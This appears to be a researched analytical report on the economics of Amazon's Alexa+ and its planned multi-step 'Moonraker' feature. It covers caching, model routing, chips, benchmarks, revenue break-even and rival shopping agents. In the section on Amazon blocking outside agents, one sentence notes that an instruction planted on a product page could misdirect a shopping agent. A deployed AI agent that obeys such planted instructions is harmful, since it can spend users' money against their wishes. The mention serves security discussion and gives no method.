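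Alexa can also store whole answers. Once a model has answered "What's the capital of Peru?", Alexa can give the same answer to the next customer for practically nothing. This works only for questions that many people ask and that have one answer for everyone. A weather forecast is right for one place and a few hours, and the answer to "Where's my car?" depends on who asks and when. Amazon also has to decide how similar two questions must be to share an answer. If the matching is too strict, Alexa rarely finds a stored answer, and if it is too loose, Alexa gives the customer the answer to a different question. Chained requests gain little from stored answers because they usually depend on current prices and times.

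Prompt caching is much more useful for chains. It cut the estimated cost of Maya's request by about 60%. Tran's team had to develop it with AWS and the model suppliers because nobody offered it when they started. They put unchanging text at the beginning of each prompt. They also replaced long identifiers with short stand-ins, partly so a code unique to one household wouldn't stop Alexa from reusing the stored work.

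With millions of customers, Alexa could share some of that work between households. If 5,000 of the 6,000 tokens in the Peru question were instructions that are the same for everybody, the question would cost about 0.45 cents instead of 1.35 at Sonnet 5.5's prices. But models tend to give more weight to the end of a prompt, so the best order for caching may not be the best for accuracy.

### Choosing a cheaper model

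For requests that do need a language model, Alexa can use model routing, which sends easy requests to cheap models and hard ones to expensive models. Alexa+ has done this since its launch, so the leaked plan was to change the share of requests each model handles. *AWS eyes AI cost savings with new cost controls* (Kelly, 2026) reported that AWS added a routing feature to Bedrock for its customers on December 1, 2026, on the grounds that not every task needs a frontier model.

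The routing decision also has to be cheap. AWS's Strands Decider models are small models for such decisions, and they score up to 255 possible answers at once instead of writing text. Strands Agents' *Amazon saves millions by replacing Sonnet 4.6 with Strands Decider* (2026) describes how two Amazon engineers used one in an internal ticketing system. *AWS Ships Strands Decider v2* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the ticketing team's labeling costs fell by 98%. Sorting tickets resembles choosing which of Alexa's experts should handle a request. But a model that only picks from a list can't write the message to Sam, and nobody has reported that Alexa uses one.

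The example below adds these measures one at a time. It uses a made-up mix of 1,000 requests: 600 simple commands, 300 questions that need one model call, and 100 chained requests like Maya's. Request sizes are the same as before. Sonnet 5.5 costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. The cheaper model costs $1 and $3, respectively, which is the price of Amazon's new Ergo model according to *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents* (Faisal, 2026).

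| Measure, added to those above it | Cost of 1,000 requests | Share spent on the 100 chained requests |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet for everything, no caching | $21.75 | 44% |
| Fixed code for the 600 commands | $13.65 | 70% |
| Cheaper model for the 300 questions | $11.54 | 83% |
| Prompt caching for the chained requests | $5.66 | 66% |
| Stored answers for 100 of the questions | $5.02 | 74% |

Together the measures save 77%, but Amazon can't expect to save that much because Alexa+ already used several models and prompt caching before the leak. The last column matters more for Moonraker because it shows that, with all the measures in place, a tenth of the requests account for about three-quarters of the cost. As Amazon makes simple requests cheaper to handle, a feature like Moonraker takes up a larger share of the budget.

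Trying a cheaper model first would save money as long as it failed less than about half the time. When it fails and Alexa then has to use Sonnet, a question costs about 2 cents, compared with 1.35 cents for Sonnet alone. Customers would give up on Alexa long before the failure rate reached half, and they would have to wait for both models whenever the first one failed. Alexa also has to detect the failure, which is difficult when the wrong answer sounds plausible.

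Amazon could also switch models in the middle of a chain, using Sonnet to work out what Maya wants and the cheaper model for the rest. One model can't reuse another's stored work, so switching saves money only if the second model needs much less text than the first, for example because it gets one short instruction instead of the whole conversation. If Sonnet made the first three of Maya's six calls and the cheaper model made the last three without caching, her request would cost 5.0 cents, compared with 3.7 cents for Sonnet alone with caching. Even if the cheaper model had the same caching discount as Sonnet, the total would be about 3.8 cents.

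### Making the chain itself shorter

Tran said in his talk that the most effective way to make Alexa+ faster was to call the language model less often. His team combined small API functions into larger ones so that one call could replace several, which also saves money. If Maya's request took four model calls instead of six, it would cost 2.9 cents with caching. Amazon has less control over this when a task involves several outside companies, because each designs its own tools.

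The team also stopped its models from writing out their reasoning in the live product. Tran said that this "chain of thought" can make a model more accurate but takes far too long, because producing a token takes much more time than reading one. Around the same time, though, Amazon reportedly tested Moonraker with Sonnet for "advanced reasoning". If Moonraker needs long reasoning to carry out multi-step tasks, Amazon can't use one of the Alexa team's main methods for keeping it fast and cheap.

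Amazon could also shorten the text the model reads at each step. In Strands Agents' *Reduced cost, better isolation, and more resilience*, AWS claims that a new feature of its agent toolkit, which manages this text, cuts costs in half. The savings depend on the task. Booking a ride through a website took an estimated 261,000 input tokens, because every page stayed in the context until the end. If Alexa replaced each page with a 500-token summary after reading it once, the total would fall to 171,000, about a third less. Summaries would save very little on Maya's original request, since its tool results are short. And if a summary left out the arrival time, Alexa couldn't tell it to Sam.

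### More work from each chip

The reported target of 50% more capacity presumably means handling 50% more requests on the same hardware, which would cut the hardware cost per request by a third. One way to add capacity is to have a GPU process several customers' requests in one batch, which makes better use of the chip but may make the first customer wait for the others. Smaller models and shorter prompts also free up capacity.

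In the earlier example, Alexa needed 300 GPUs for its busiest hour. With 50% more capacity per GPU, it would need 200. Amazon saves money only if it rents out the other 100 through AWS or uses them to avoid buying more later. The added capacity helps chained requests as much as simple ones. Some chained jobs are even easier to schedule, because a customer who asks Alexa to book a plumber for next week won't mind if Alexa finishes the booking an hour later.

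Amazon also designs its own AI chips, called Trainium. Jassy wrote in a shareholder letter that Trainium2 offered about 30% better price-performance than comparable GPUs, and that Trainium3 was 30–40% better than Trainium2. Together, these figures mean that Trainium3 does the same work for 41–45% less than those GPUs. If that saving applied to Moonraker's whole $100 million forecast, it would reduce it to $55–59 million. The real saving would probably be smaller, because GPUs have improved since Trainium2 came out and Jassy has an incentive to choose a flattering comparison.

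Engineers have to adapt a model's software before it runs well on Trainium, but Amazon has already done this for many models. Jassy wrote in a letter that most of Bedrock's inference runs on Trainium. Amazon says Anthropic has also agreed to use up to five gigawatts of Trainium capacity, so Moonraker could keep using Claude if it moved off Nvidia's chips. The bigger obstacle is a shortage of Trainium chips. In the same letter, Jassy described Trainium3 as nearly fully subscribed, so AWS can't rent a chip to a customer if Alexa is using it.

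The newest version, Trainium3SR, could matter more for speed than for cost. It pairs Trainium3 with a second chip built around fast memory (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo*). Ergo produces more than 400 tokens per second on Bedrock and 2,200 on the new system, according to *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026). If a model wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning in each of Maya's six calls, she would wait 15 seconds at the lower speed and less than 3 at the higher one. That would make reasoning practical on a speaker. But Amazon offers the faster mode only as a limited preview and hasn't announced its price, so it may not make Alexa cheaper to run.

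### Why test Moonraker on Claude?

Going by the dates in TechNews and Miranda, Amazon was testing Moonraker on Sonnet in the same months it was planning to move Alexa+ toward its own models. If the amounts are right, Moonraker's $100 million would offset more than a fifth of the planned savings.

The two efforts are compatible if Claude handled the hard tasks and Amazon's models handled the rest. In February 2025, people familiar with Alexa+ described that arrangement to CNBC, in a story carried by NBC Miami. They also said that Amazon could use some of Anthropic's capacity for free for 18 months, so Claude may have looked cheaper when Amazon designed Alexa+ than it did later. Amazon called the report false. PYMNTS's *Amazon Denies Anthropic AI Is Powering Advanced Alexa Capabilities* reports that, according to a spokesperson, Amazon's Nova models had handled more than 70% of conversations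 over the previous four weeks, including complex ones.

Even if Amazon's figure is right, Claude could have accounted for most of the cost. If Nova handled 70% of conversations and Claude 30%, and a Claude conversation cost five times as much as a Nova one, Claude would account for 68% of spending. Moving a third of Claude's conversations to Nova would cut total spending by about 18%, while making Nova conversations a third cheaper would cut it by about 11%.

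Amazon had reason to be cautious about moving back to its own models. 9to5Mac (2024) reported that Amazon turned to Claude because an early version of the new Alexa running on in-house models sometimes took six or seven seconds to respond. Amazon's models later improved, but Perloff, in *Amazon Tries to Move Beyond AI Basics*, described them as a reliable, cheap alternative that didn't fully replace rivals' models, even in Amazon's own products.

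Amazon may also have meant to use Sonnet only for development. A team can use a strong model to find out whether a feature is possible, then look for the cheapest model that can do it. One way to make such a model is distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. The Decoder reports that some Amazon engineers were already distilling Anthropic's models for internal use, and that Amazon has certain rights to do so. Records of Sonnet completing thousands of chained requests would be good training material for a smaller Moonraker model. The smaller model might handle common cases well but fail on rare ones, such as when the street outside the library is closed.

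The new contract with Anthropic will make these savings more urgent. If Amazon pays for hours of computing until 2027, a shorter prompt saves money only when it lets Amazon buy fewer hours. Once Amazon pays by the token, every token Alexa avoids using will lower the bill. The Next Web reports that Amazon was also considering OpenAI's models as a cheaper alternative, so it could replace Claude without using its own models.

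### Amazon's own models in 2026

Amazon's in-house options changed a good deal during the year. In June, Peter DeSantis, who oversees its AI models and chips, admitted that the models "haven't been at the very frontier" for the most demanding work. He hoped to be among the leaders within a year (Stan, 2026, *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic*).

On July 28, five days after the report that Alexa was moving to Amazon's own models, Business Insider reported that Amazon was winding down most of them. These included the high-end Nova models Premier and Omni, the video generator Reel and the image generator Canvas (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Amazon Winds Down Most Flagship AI Models in Strategy Overhaul*, 2026). Existing customers could keep using them, but Amazon was moving its resources to Frontier Model Research, a new group led by Pieter Abbeel (Constantin, *Amazon winds down most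 of its Nova AI models*, 2026). A spokesperson told MediaPost that the company's models evolve with customers' needs (*Amazon Phases Out Some AI Models, Advances Others*, 2026).

The two reports conflict less than they seem to, because the Alexa documents were at least several months old by then and a small, cheap model for simple questions doesn't have to be at the frontier. None of the four models named is an obvious choice for that job. But the wind-down made any plan to run Moonraker on a future high-end Nova model less promising, since Amazon had stopped treating that line as a priority.

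Abbeel's group released its first model, Ergo, on December 1. It is open-weight, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, but uses only 55 billion of them for each token, which keeps the cost down. At Bedrock's prices and without caching, Maya's request would cost 4.6 cents on Ergo, compared with 9.6 cents on Sonnet 5.5. Amazon's own cost would be lower still. As SemiAnalysis explains, a cloud company that owns a model pays mainly for hardware and electricity, while one that resells another company's model also shares the revenue.

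Amazon (2026) published these results for Ergo alongside two of the strongest closed models:

| Test | Ergo | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 74.2 | 71.3 | 71.2 |
| AutomationBench-AA (agents) | 70.0 | 69.5 | 68.5 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 21.3 | 61.2 | 67.9 |
| FMR-Bench (software tasks from Amazon's businesses) | 65.4 | 85.3 | 80.8 |

The AutomationBench scores, which come from an independently run leaderboard, are the most encouraging for an assistant that has to carry out tasks. The results in the last row are less favorable, and Amazon considers such tasks the most objective measure because it kept their data out of Ergo's training. One analyst told Herrera that Ergo "keeps them in the model game, but it doesn't leapfrog anyone". None of these tests involves a noisy kitchen or a customer who changes her mind halfway through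 a task.

As of December 5, 2026, no source had reported that Ergo or a successor would run Alexa. Amazon presents Ergo as a model for software engineering and business agents, and the Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle's *Amazon Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model, Faster Chip* (2026) describes it similarly. Amazon could still adapt it for Alexa, and the Alexa team will probably at least try. But Amazon is also keeping Claude. A day after Ergo's release, it announced new ways for business customers to run Claude (*AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations*, 2026).

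### Falling prices and rising bills

Amazon would save a lot just by waiting. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $100 million would cost about $28 million six months later. The budget document's reported reason for delaying Moonraker was to ease spending. Falling costs are a much better reason, because a delay could make the finished product cheaper as well as move the bill to another year.

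Moonraker might not get the full benefit of falling prices. Epoch AI's figure applies to a buyer who keeps switching to the cheapest model that is good enough. A buyer who stays with Sonnet sees a smaller fall in price but gets a better model with each version. Sonnet's price fell by a third in 2026, and The Changelog at first described the lower price as an offer that would end in August. Amazon would also have to test the whole assistant again with each switch, since a new model may call tools differently. GPUs that Amazon has already reserved don't get cheaper when a better model comes out, although they can do more work with it.

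Total spending can rise even while prices fall, because it also depends on how many requests people make and how much computing each one takes. For example, a household might switch from simple questions at 1.35 cents each to chained requests with long reasoning at 9.7 cents each, about seven times as much. If the number of requests also doubled, Amazon would spend more than 14 times as much at the old prices, and a 13-fold fall in price wouldn't quite make up for it. Other companies have felt the same pressure, according to Nolan's 2026 report for Fortune, *Companies are shifting toward cheaper open‑source AI models to rein in costs*, in which Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, describes them moving to cheaper models.

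Amazon has also had trouble predicting what its own AI projects will cost. *Amazon's $1.8m Claude blunder shows AI's runaway costs* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one internal job using Claude went 860% over budget, cost $1.8 million and failed. A single Alexa request could never cost that much, but an agent that keeps retrying a failed booking could easily use ten times the computing its designers expected. Amazon could limit each request to, say, 12 model calls. Some requests would then go unfinished, and Alexa would have to tell the customer, for example, that it had booked the car but not sent the text.

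## Would a more capable Alexa earn back its cost?

Amazon could recover $100 million with a very small increase in how much its customers buy. Nobody outside the company knows whether Moonraker would cause even that, because Amazon's published evidence mostly compares people who chose to use its assistants with people who didn't. Amazon might also pay for the project as a defense, since Meta and OpenAI now offer agents that shop and run errands, and these could come between Amazon and its customers.

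### Where the money could come from

Prime members get Alexa+ at no extra charge, so a member who starts making chained requests adds to Amazon's costs without paying more. Amazon would have to recover those costs indirectly. It can more easily profit from people who pay $19.99 a month for Alexa+ alone. At the earlier estimate of 3.7 cents for Maya's request, their fee covers the computing for about 540 such requests a month, or 18 a day.

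The table shows how much each source would have to add in a year to bring in $100 million, assuming a 5% profit on goods and devices and a 1% booking fee.

| Source | What would bring in $100 million |
|---|---|
| Prime membership | 720,000 more members at $139, ignoring the cost of their deliveries and video |
| Separate subscription | 417,000 more people paying for a full year |
| Shopping | $2 billion in additional sales at 5% profit |
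| Advertising | About 11 hours' worth of Amazon's current ad sales |
| Partner fees | A 1% fee on $10 billion of rides, meals and other bookings |
| Devices | 20 million more Echo Dots at $99.99 and 5% profit |

Retail Dive (2026) reported from Amazon's July earnings call that shoppers who try Alexa+ join Prime at nearly 25% higher rates. If 40 out of every 1,000 nonmembers would normally join, about 50 would join after trying Alexa+. Gaining 720,000 extra members would then require 72 million nonmembers to try it. Some of the difference may come from people who were already thinking about joining. The figure also covers Alexa+ as a whole, so only the members Moonraker itself attracted or kept would count toward recovering its cost.

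Advertising is a much bigger business, with sales of $19.64 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). But a speaker is a poor place for ads because it has to read each one aloud while the customer waits, whereas a page of search results can show a dozen at once. An assistant that completes a whole job from one request also has fewer chances to show the customer ads along the way.

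Partner fees suit Moonraker better. If a ride company paid Amazon 0.3% of Maya's $12.50 fare, that would cover the estimated computing cost of her request, even though Amazon would earn nothing from the text to Sam. Companies usually keep fee terms confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether Uber or Grubhub pays Amazon anything for a booking.

### A record of losses

Alexa has consistently lost money since its release in 2014, according to the Reuters story in Dunya News. The best available figure covers Amazon's whole devices business, which lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021, according to GeekWire's account of a Wall Street Journal report based on internal documents. Thurrott's *Amazon Reportedly Lost Over $25 Billion on its Devices Business* notes that this business also includes Kindles, Fire TV sticks and video doorbells.

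That is about $5 billion a year, which matches an earlier Journal figure that Fortune (2022) repeated. Both numbers come from the same newspaper and from Amazon's internal documents, so the match is only modest confirmation. Amazon reports results for North America, International and AWS but not for devices, so its accounts don't show whether the losses have shrunk.

Amazon sold the devices at very thin margins and hoped owners would spend more on other things, but few did much shopping with their Echo speakers. According to Thurrott, a former senior manager told the Journal that people inside the company feared Amazon had hired 10,000 staff only to produce a "smart timer".

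An internal measure called "downstream impact" made the losses look more acceptable by giving each product a financial value based on how much its owners spent elsewhere at Amazon. Such a measure can easily credit an Echo with purchases the household would have made on a phone anyway, and it can count the same purchase toward two products if a family owns both. The Journal reported that Jassy was trying to address this. Amazon replied that the devices organization had established "numerous profitable businesses" and that it looks at the value customers get from using its services, not only from buying devices.

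If Amazon justified Moonraker in the same way, its forecasts of income would deserve the same suspicion.

### What Amazon's usage figures show

In Amazon's latest shareholder letter, Jassy wrote that since the change to Alexa+, customers were talking to Alexa twice as much, "completing purchases on devices three times more", streaming 25% more music and using smart-home features 50% more. The Next Web shortened the claim about purchases to say that people order three times as often, but the letter's phrase "on devices" excludes what they buy through Amazon's website.

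Even if a household triples its purchases through Alexa, Amazon may earn little more. If the household used to buy one $25 item a year through its Echo and now buys three, Amazon sells an extra $50 of goods and makes $2.50 at a 5% margin. It makes less if the household would otherwise have ordered the same things on a phone.

More conversation is an even weaker sign of profit, because conversation costs Amazon money and can reflect failure. The reviewer David Pogue, for example, had to tell Alexa+ several times that he wanted Grubhub. By October 2026 Amazon had raised its claim to "two to three times more" conversation. It also said that hundreds of millions of customers were using "the new Alexa experiences", a phrase that may cover more than Alexa+.

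The most impressive sales figures are for Alexa for Shopping, the assistant inside Amazon's store that replaced an earlier one called Rufus in May 2026. *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta's Muse* (Constantin, 2026) describes customers using it to make shopping lists, ask about refunds and change recurring deliveries. These figures don't cover Alexa+, the household assistant that Moonraker would extend.

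On October 29, Jassy told analysts that more than 400 million customers had used Alexa for Shopping in the past year and that interactions had grown 570%. US customers who use it spend 50% more per order than those who don't. Three months earlier, the figures were 350 million customers and 40% more per order.

The 50% gap doesn't show that the assistant causes anyone to spend more. People are more likely to ask for help with a television than with toothpaste, and heavy shoppers may be more likely to try a new shopping tool. Suppose a routine order costs $30 and a considered purchase costs $120. If considered purchases make up a third of the orders from people who don't use the assistant and two-thirds of the orders from people who do, the averages are $60 and $90, a 50% gap even if the assistant never changed what anybody bought.

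The figure also measures spending per order, not per year. If the assistant helps a customer combine two $40 orders into one, the average order doubles to $80. Amazon may save on delivery, but it sells nothing extra.

The increase from 40% to 50% is slight evidence of a real effect. If the first users were the keenest shoppers, 50 million new users should have narrowed the gap. But people buy different things at different times of year, and this year's Prime Day sale fell in the second quarter in most large countries, so the two figures may not be comparable.

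A randomized test would show whether the assistant increases spending. Amazon would offer it to a random half of a large group of customers and withhold it from the rest. After several months, it would compare total spending, after returns, for *everyone* in each half, including those who were offered the assistant and never used it. Leaving them out would skew the comparison toward keen shoppers, who are more likely to use the assistant and would spend more anyway. If the first half spent an average of $1,010 each and the second half $1,000, the offer would have added $10 in sales per customer. If 40% of those offered the assistant used it, that would be $25 per user.

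On an earnings call in late 2025, Jassy said Rufus was on track for more than $10 billion a year in "incremental" sales, according to PYMNTS's *Jassy Bets Big on AI Agents as AWS Surges 22%*. "Incremental" means sales that Amazon wouldn't otherwise have made. At a 5% margin, $10 billion in sales would yield $500 million, five times Moonraker's forecast. Supporting Jassy's claim would take a randomized test. If the $10 billion figure came from one, it is better evidence than any of Amazon's comparisons between users and nonusers. If Amazon worked it out from the habits of people who chose Rufus, it has the same flaw as the 50%. Amazon reported at about the same time that Rufus users were 60% more likely to complete a purchase, but that may be because people who ask about a product often already intend to buy one.

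Even a solid result for a shopping assistant would apply only loosely to Moonraker, because a request like "Book me a ride and text my friend" doesn't involve anything Amazon sells.

### How much more would people have to buy?

A cost of $100 million spread over 10 million users is $10 each. If Amazon keeps 5 cents of profit from every dollar of sales, each user has to buy $200 more a year to cover that.

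| Users | Cost per user | Extra purchases at 5% profit | Extra purchases at 7.7% profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $100 | $2,000 | $1,300 |
| 10 million | $10 | $200 | $130 |
| 100 million | $1 | $20 | $13 |

The 5% margin is a reasonable assumption. In 2025, Amazon's operating profit was 6.9% of sales in North America and 5.8% in its North America and International segments combined. In the third quarter of 2026, the North American margin was 7.7%, according to Amazon (2026). These segments also include advertising and subscriptions, which probably have higher margins than detergent. But an additional order can earn more than the average one, because Amazon has already paid for the warehouse and the website.

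At a 5% margin, Moonraker would have to generate $2 billion in additional sales to cover its cost, regardless of the number of users. Amazon sells that much outside AWS in about 28 hours, so Moonraker could pay for itself with an effect on shopping that few customers would notice. Covering Alexa's whole reported cloud bill for 2026, the less reliable figure of $1.7 billion, would take $34 billion in additional sales, or almost 6% of what Amazon sold outside AWS in 2025.

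The table uses a fixed cost, which is right for GPUs that Amazon has already reserved. But if the cost depends on use, the number of users matters much less. At 3.7 cents a request, the $10 in the middle row pays for 270 chained requests a year, or about five a week. The $100 in the top row pays for more than seven a day, which hardly anyone would make, so the bill for a million users should be well under $100 million. The $1 in the bottom row pays for about one request every two weeks. If all 100 million people made five a week, the bill would be $1 billion.

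A more useful test is therefore the break-even point for a single request. To recover 3.7 cents at a 5% margin, Amazon has to sell an extra 74 cents' worth of goods for each chained request. If long reasoning raises the cost to 9.7 cents, the extra sales needed rise to $1.94. Sales of that size are plausible for "order the ingredients for lasagna and add dinner to my calendar", but much less so for Maya's ride.

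The $100 million also covers only GPUs. Engineers' salaries, customer support and refunds for mistaken bookings would raise all of these thresholds.

### Agents from Meta, OpenAI, Google and Apple

In early September 2026, Meta released Muse, an assistant that connects to a person's calendar, email and other phone functions and carries out tasks by itself. *Amazon CEO says shopping agents like Meta's Muse 'not great'* (Herrera, 2026) reports that it soon replaced ChatGPT as the top free app in Apple's App Store. In October, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set it up. Some of them may have tried it once and stopped using it.

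Zuckerberg said shopping was the most common use of Muse. More than a quarter of its users had shopped with it, and the average purchase was more than $200. If each of those shoppers made one purchase, they spent at least $500 million in about six weeks. Amazon's North American sales over a similar period were about $52 billion, so Muse had reached about 1% of that figure almost immediately.

OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts that the user connects. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026) reported that OpenAI launched them in September for more expensive plans and opened them on December 2 to people who pay $20 a month. Alexa+ by itself costs $19.99 a month. By December 5, the wider access had lasted only three days, so any count of users would be weak evidence of demand.

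Google and Apple compete with Alexa in the home. In 2025, Google introduced Gemini for Home to replace Google Assistant on its speakers. Basic use is free, and paid plans start at $10 a month. Apple includes Siri with its HomePod speakers at no extra charge. Together, the two companies also make the software that runs most phones, where people keep their contacts and messages. This gives them an advantage with requests like Maya's, since a phone already handles texting Sam well. The companies' totals for assistant users across phones and speakers wouldn't show how many households trust a speaker to run errands.

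Muse and Dots don't share Alexa's problem of silence during a task, because users can put their phones away until the app finishes. Alexa's advantage is that people nearby can speak to it when their hands are busy, such as while baking. In his letter, Jassy counts 600 million active endpoints for Alexa, including cars, offices and televisions. He also argues that Amazon's shopping assistant already has a customer's purchase history, address and payment details, which an outside agent has to ask for.

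### Who may shop on Amazon?

Amazon has tried to keep outside agents off its store. Its public fight with Perplexity, an AI search company whose agent can buy things for users, started in November 2025, according to *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* (Campbell, 2026). A federal court temporarily barred the agent from Amazon's site in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western US, overturned that order on August 4.

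The legal question was who "accesses" a website when an agent visits it. Amazon argued that Perplexity was violating computer hacking laws by entering its servers. Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot* reports that the court thought this claim was unlikely to succeed. The court viewed the person using the agent as the one accessing the site, according to Rijo's *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) quotes the judges as adding that a ban "would impair consumer choice".

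Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless". On September 10 the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The ruling was about a temporary ban, so it didn't decide the lawsuit.

Less than two weeks later, Amazon blocked Muse. Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* that Amazon had first asked Meta to remove Amazon's site from the assistant, citing security, privacy and transparency. Amazon also said that Muse's access would break the conditions its customers had agreed to. Amazon had lost a court order when it lost the Perplexity appeal, but a company can still try to block agents with its own software. Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents as well, according to the headline of TechSpot's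 *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

The security argument is serious because an agent in someone's Amazon account can spend money, and an instruction planted on a product page could misdirect it. But Amazon also has a commercial motive for blocking outside agents. An agent that goes straight to a product skips the ads on the way, and Herrera calls those ads a key source of Amazon's profit. Jassy offered a different defense in October, saying that few people shop through outside agents because the experience is "still not great". If so, Amazon has less commercial reason to block them.

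Meta has publicly been more accommodating. It has signed up Shopify, Walmart and Best Buy, and Zuckerberg said Meta would work with other companies "on the terms that makes sense for them". Jassy also expects to work with outside agents eventually, though he believes Alexa for Shopping will remain the main agent people use on Amazon.

Moonraker would put Amazon on the other side of this argument. To book a ride or a meal, Alexa needs access to other companies' services, and those companies could raise the same worries about security and lost customers. Alexa+ mostly works with companies that have agreed to connect, so Amazon's position is consistent. But a ride company with its own app and ads could demand payment for access or withdraw it, and without access Alexa couldn't complete a multi-step task that depends on that company's rides.

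### Spend now or wait?

The main argument for spending now is that users form habits. Someone who has connected a calendar, an email account and a payment card to Muse has little reason to do it all again for Alexa. If outside agents cut Amazon's ad sales by 1%, the company would lose about $790 million a year at the current rate, and Moonraker would pay for itself by preventing an eighth of that loss. There is no sign of such a loss yet. Ad growth slowed to 11% in the third quarter, but Jassy said that outside agents weren't the cause. Alexa for Shopping also protects ad sales more directly than a feature that books taxis.

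Amazon would also learn from an early release. Engineers can't anticipate every odd reply a ride company might send, and they will find many of them only when customers make real requests.

Falling AI prices are a weaker reason to delay Moonraker than they seem, because a product launched today also gets cheaper to run as prices fall, unless Amazon has committed to expensive GPUs. A six-month delay therefore saves only six months of costs, about $50 million at the project's forecast rate. Starting immediately is better if those six months bring in $1 billion of additional sales, or an equivalent gain in loyalty, but the public evidence doesn't come close to showing that they would.

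The shortage of GPUs is another reason to wait. Jassy said in the summer that even $220 billion of capital spending wouldn't give Amazon enough capacity to meet this year's demand, according to *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). In the third quarter, AWS made about 39 cents of operating profit on each dollar of sales, compared with less than 8 cents for the North American business. Renting a scarce chip to an AWS customer is a much safer way to make money than using it to test whether a more capable Alexa would get people to buy more groceries. Cash is also tighter, with Amazon's free cash flow at negative $42.4 billion for the year to September.

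Reliability is another reason for Amazon to wait. If Alexa sends a car to the wrong address the first time Maya tries a chained request, she may never try again, and Amazon would have to win her back with a better version a year later.

Amazon could run the randomized test on Moonraker itself without launching it to everyone or delaying it for long. It could assign households rather than individuals, since people share a speaker. Suppose yearly spending has a standard deviation of $2,000 across households, and a tenth of the households offered Moonraker use it about five times a week. Each household that uses it would cost Amazon $10 a year and have to buy $200 more to cover that, an average of $20 across all households offered it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a $20 difference at the usual 5% significance level, Amazon would need about 157,000 households in each group. Computing for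 the roughly 15,700 that use Moonraker would cost about $157,000 for the year, less than 0.2% of the reported forecast.
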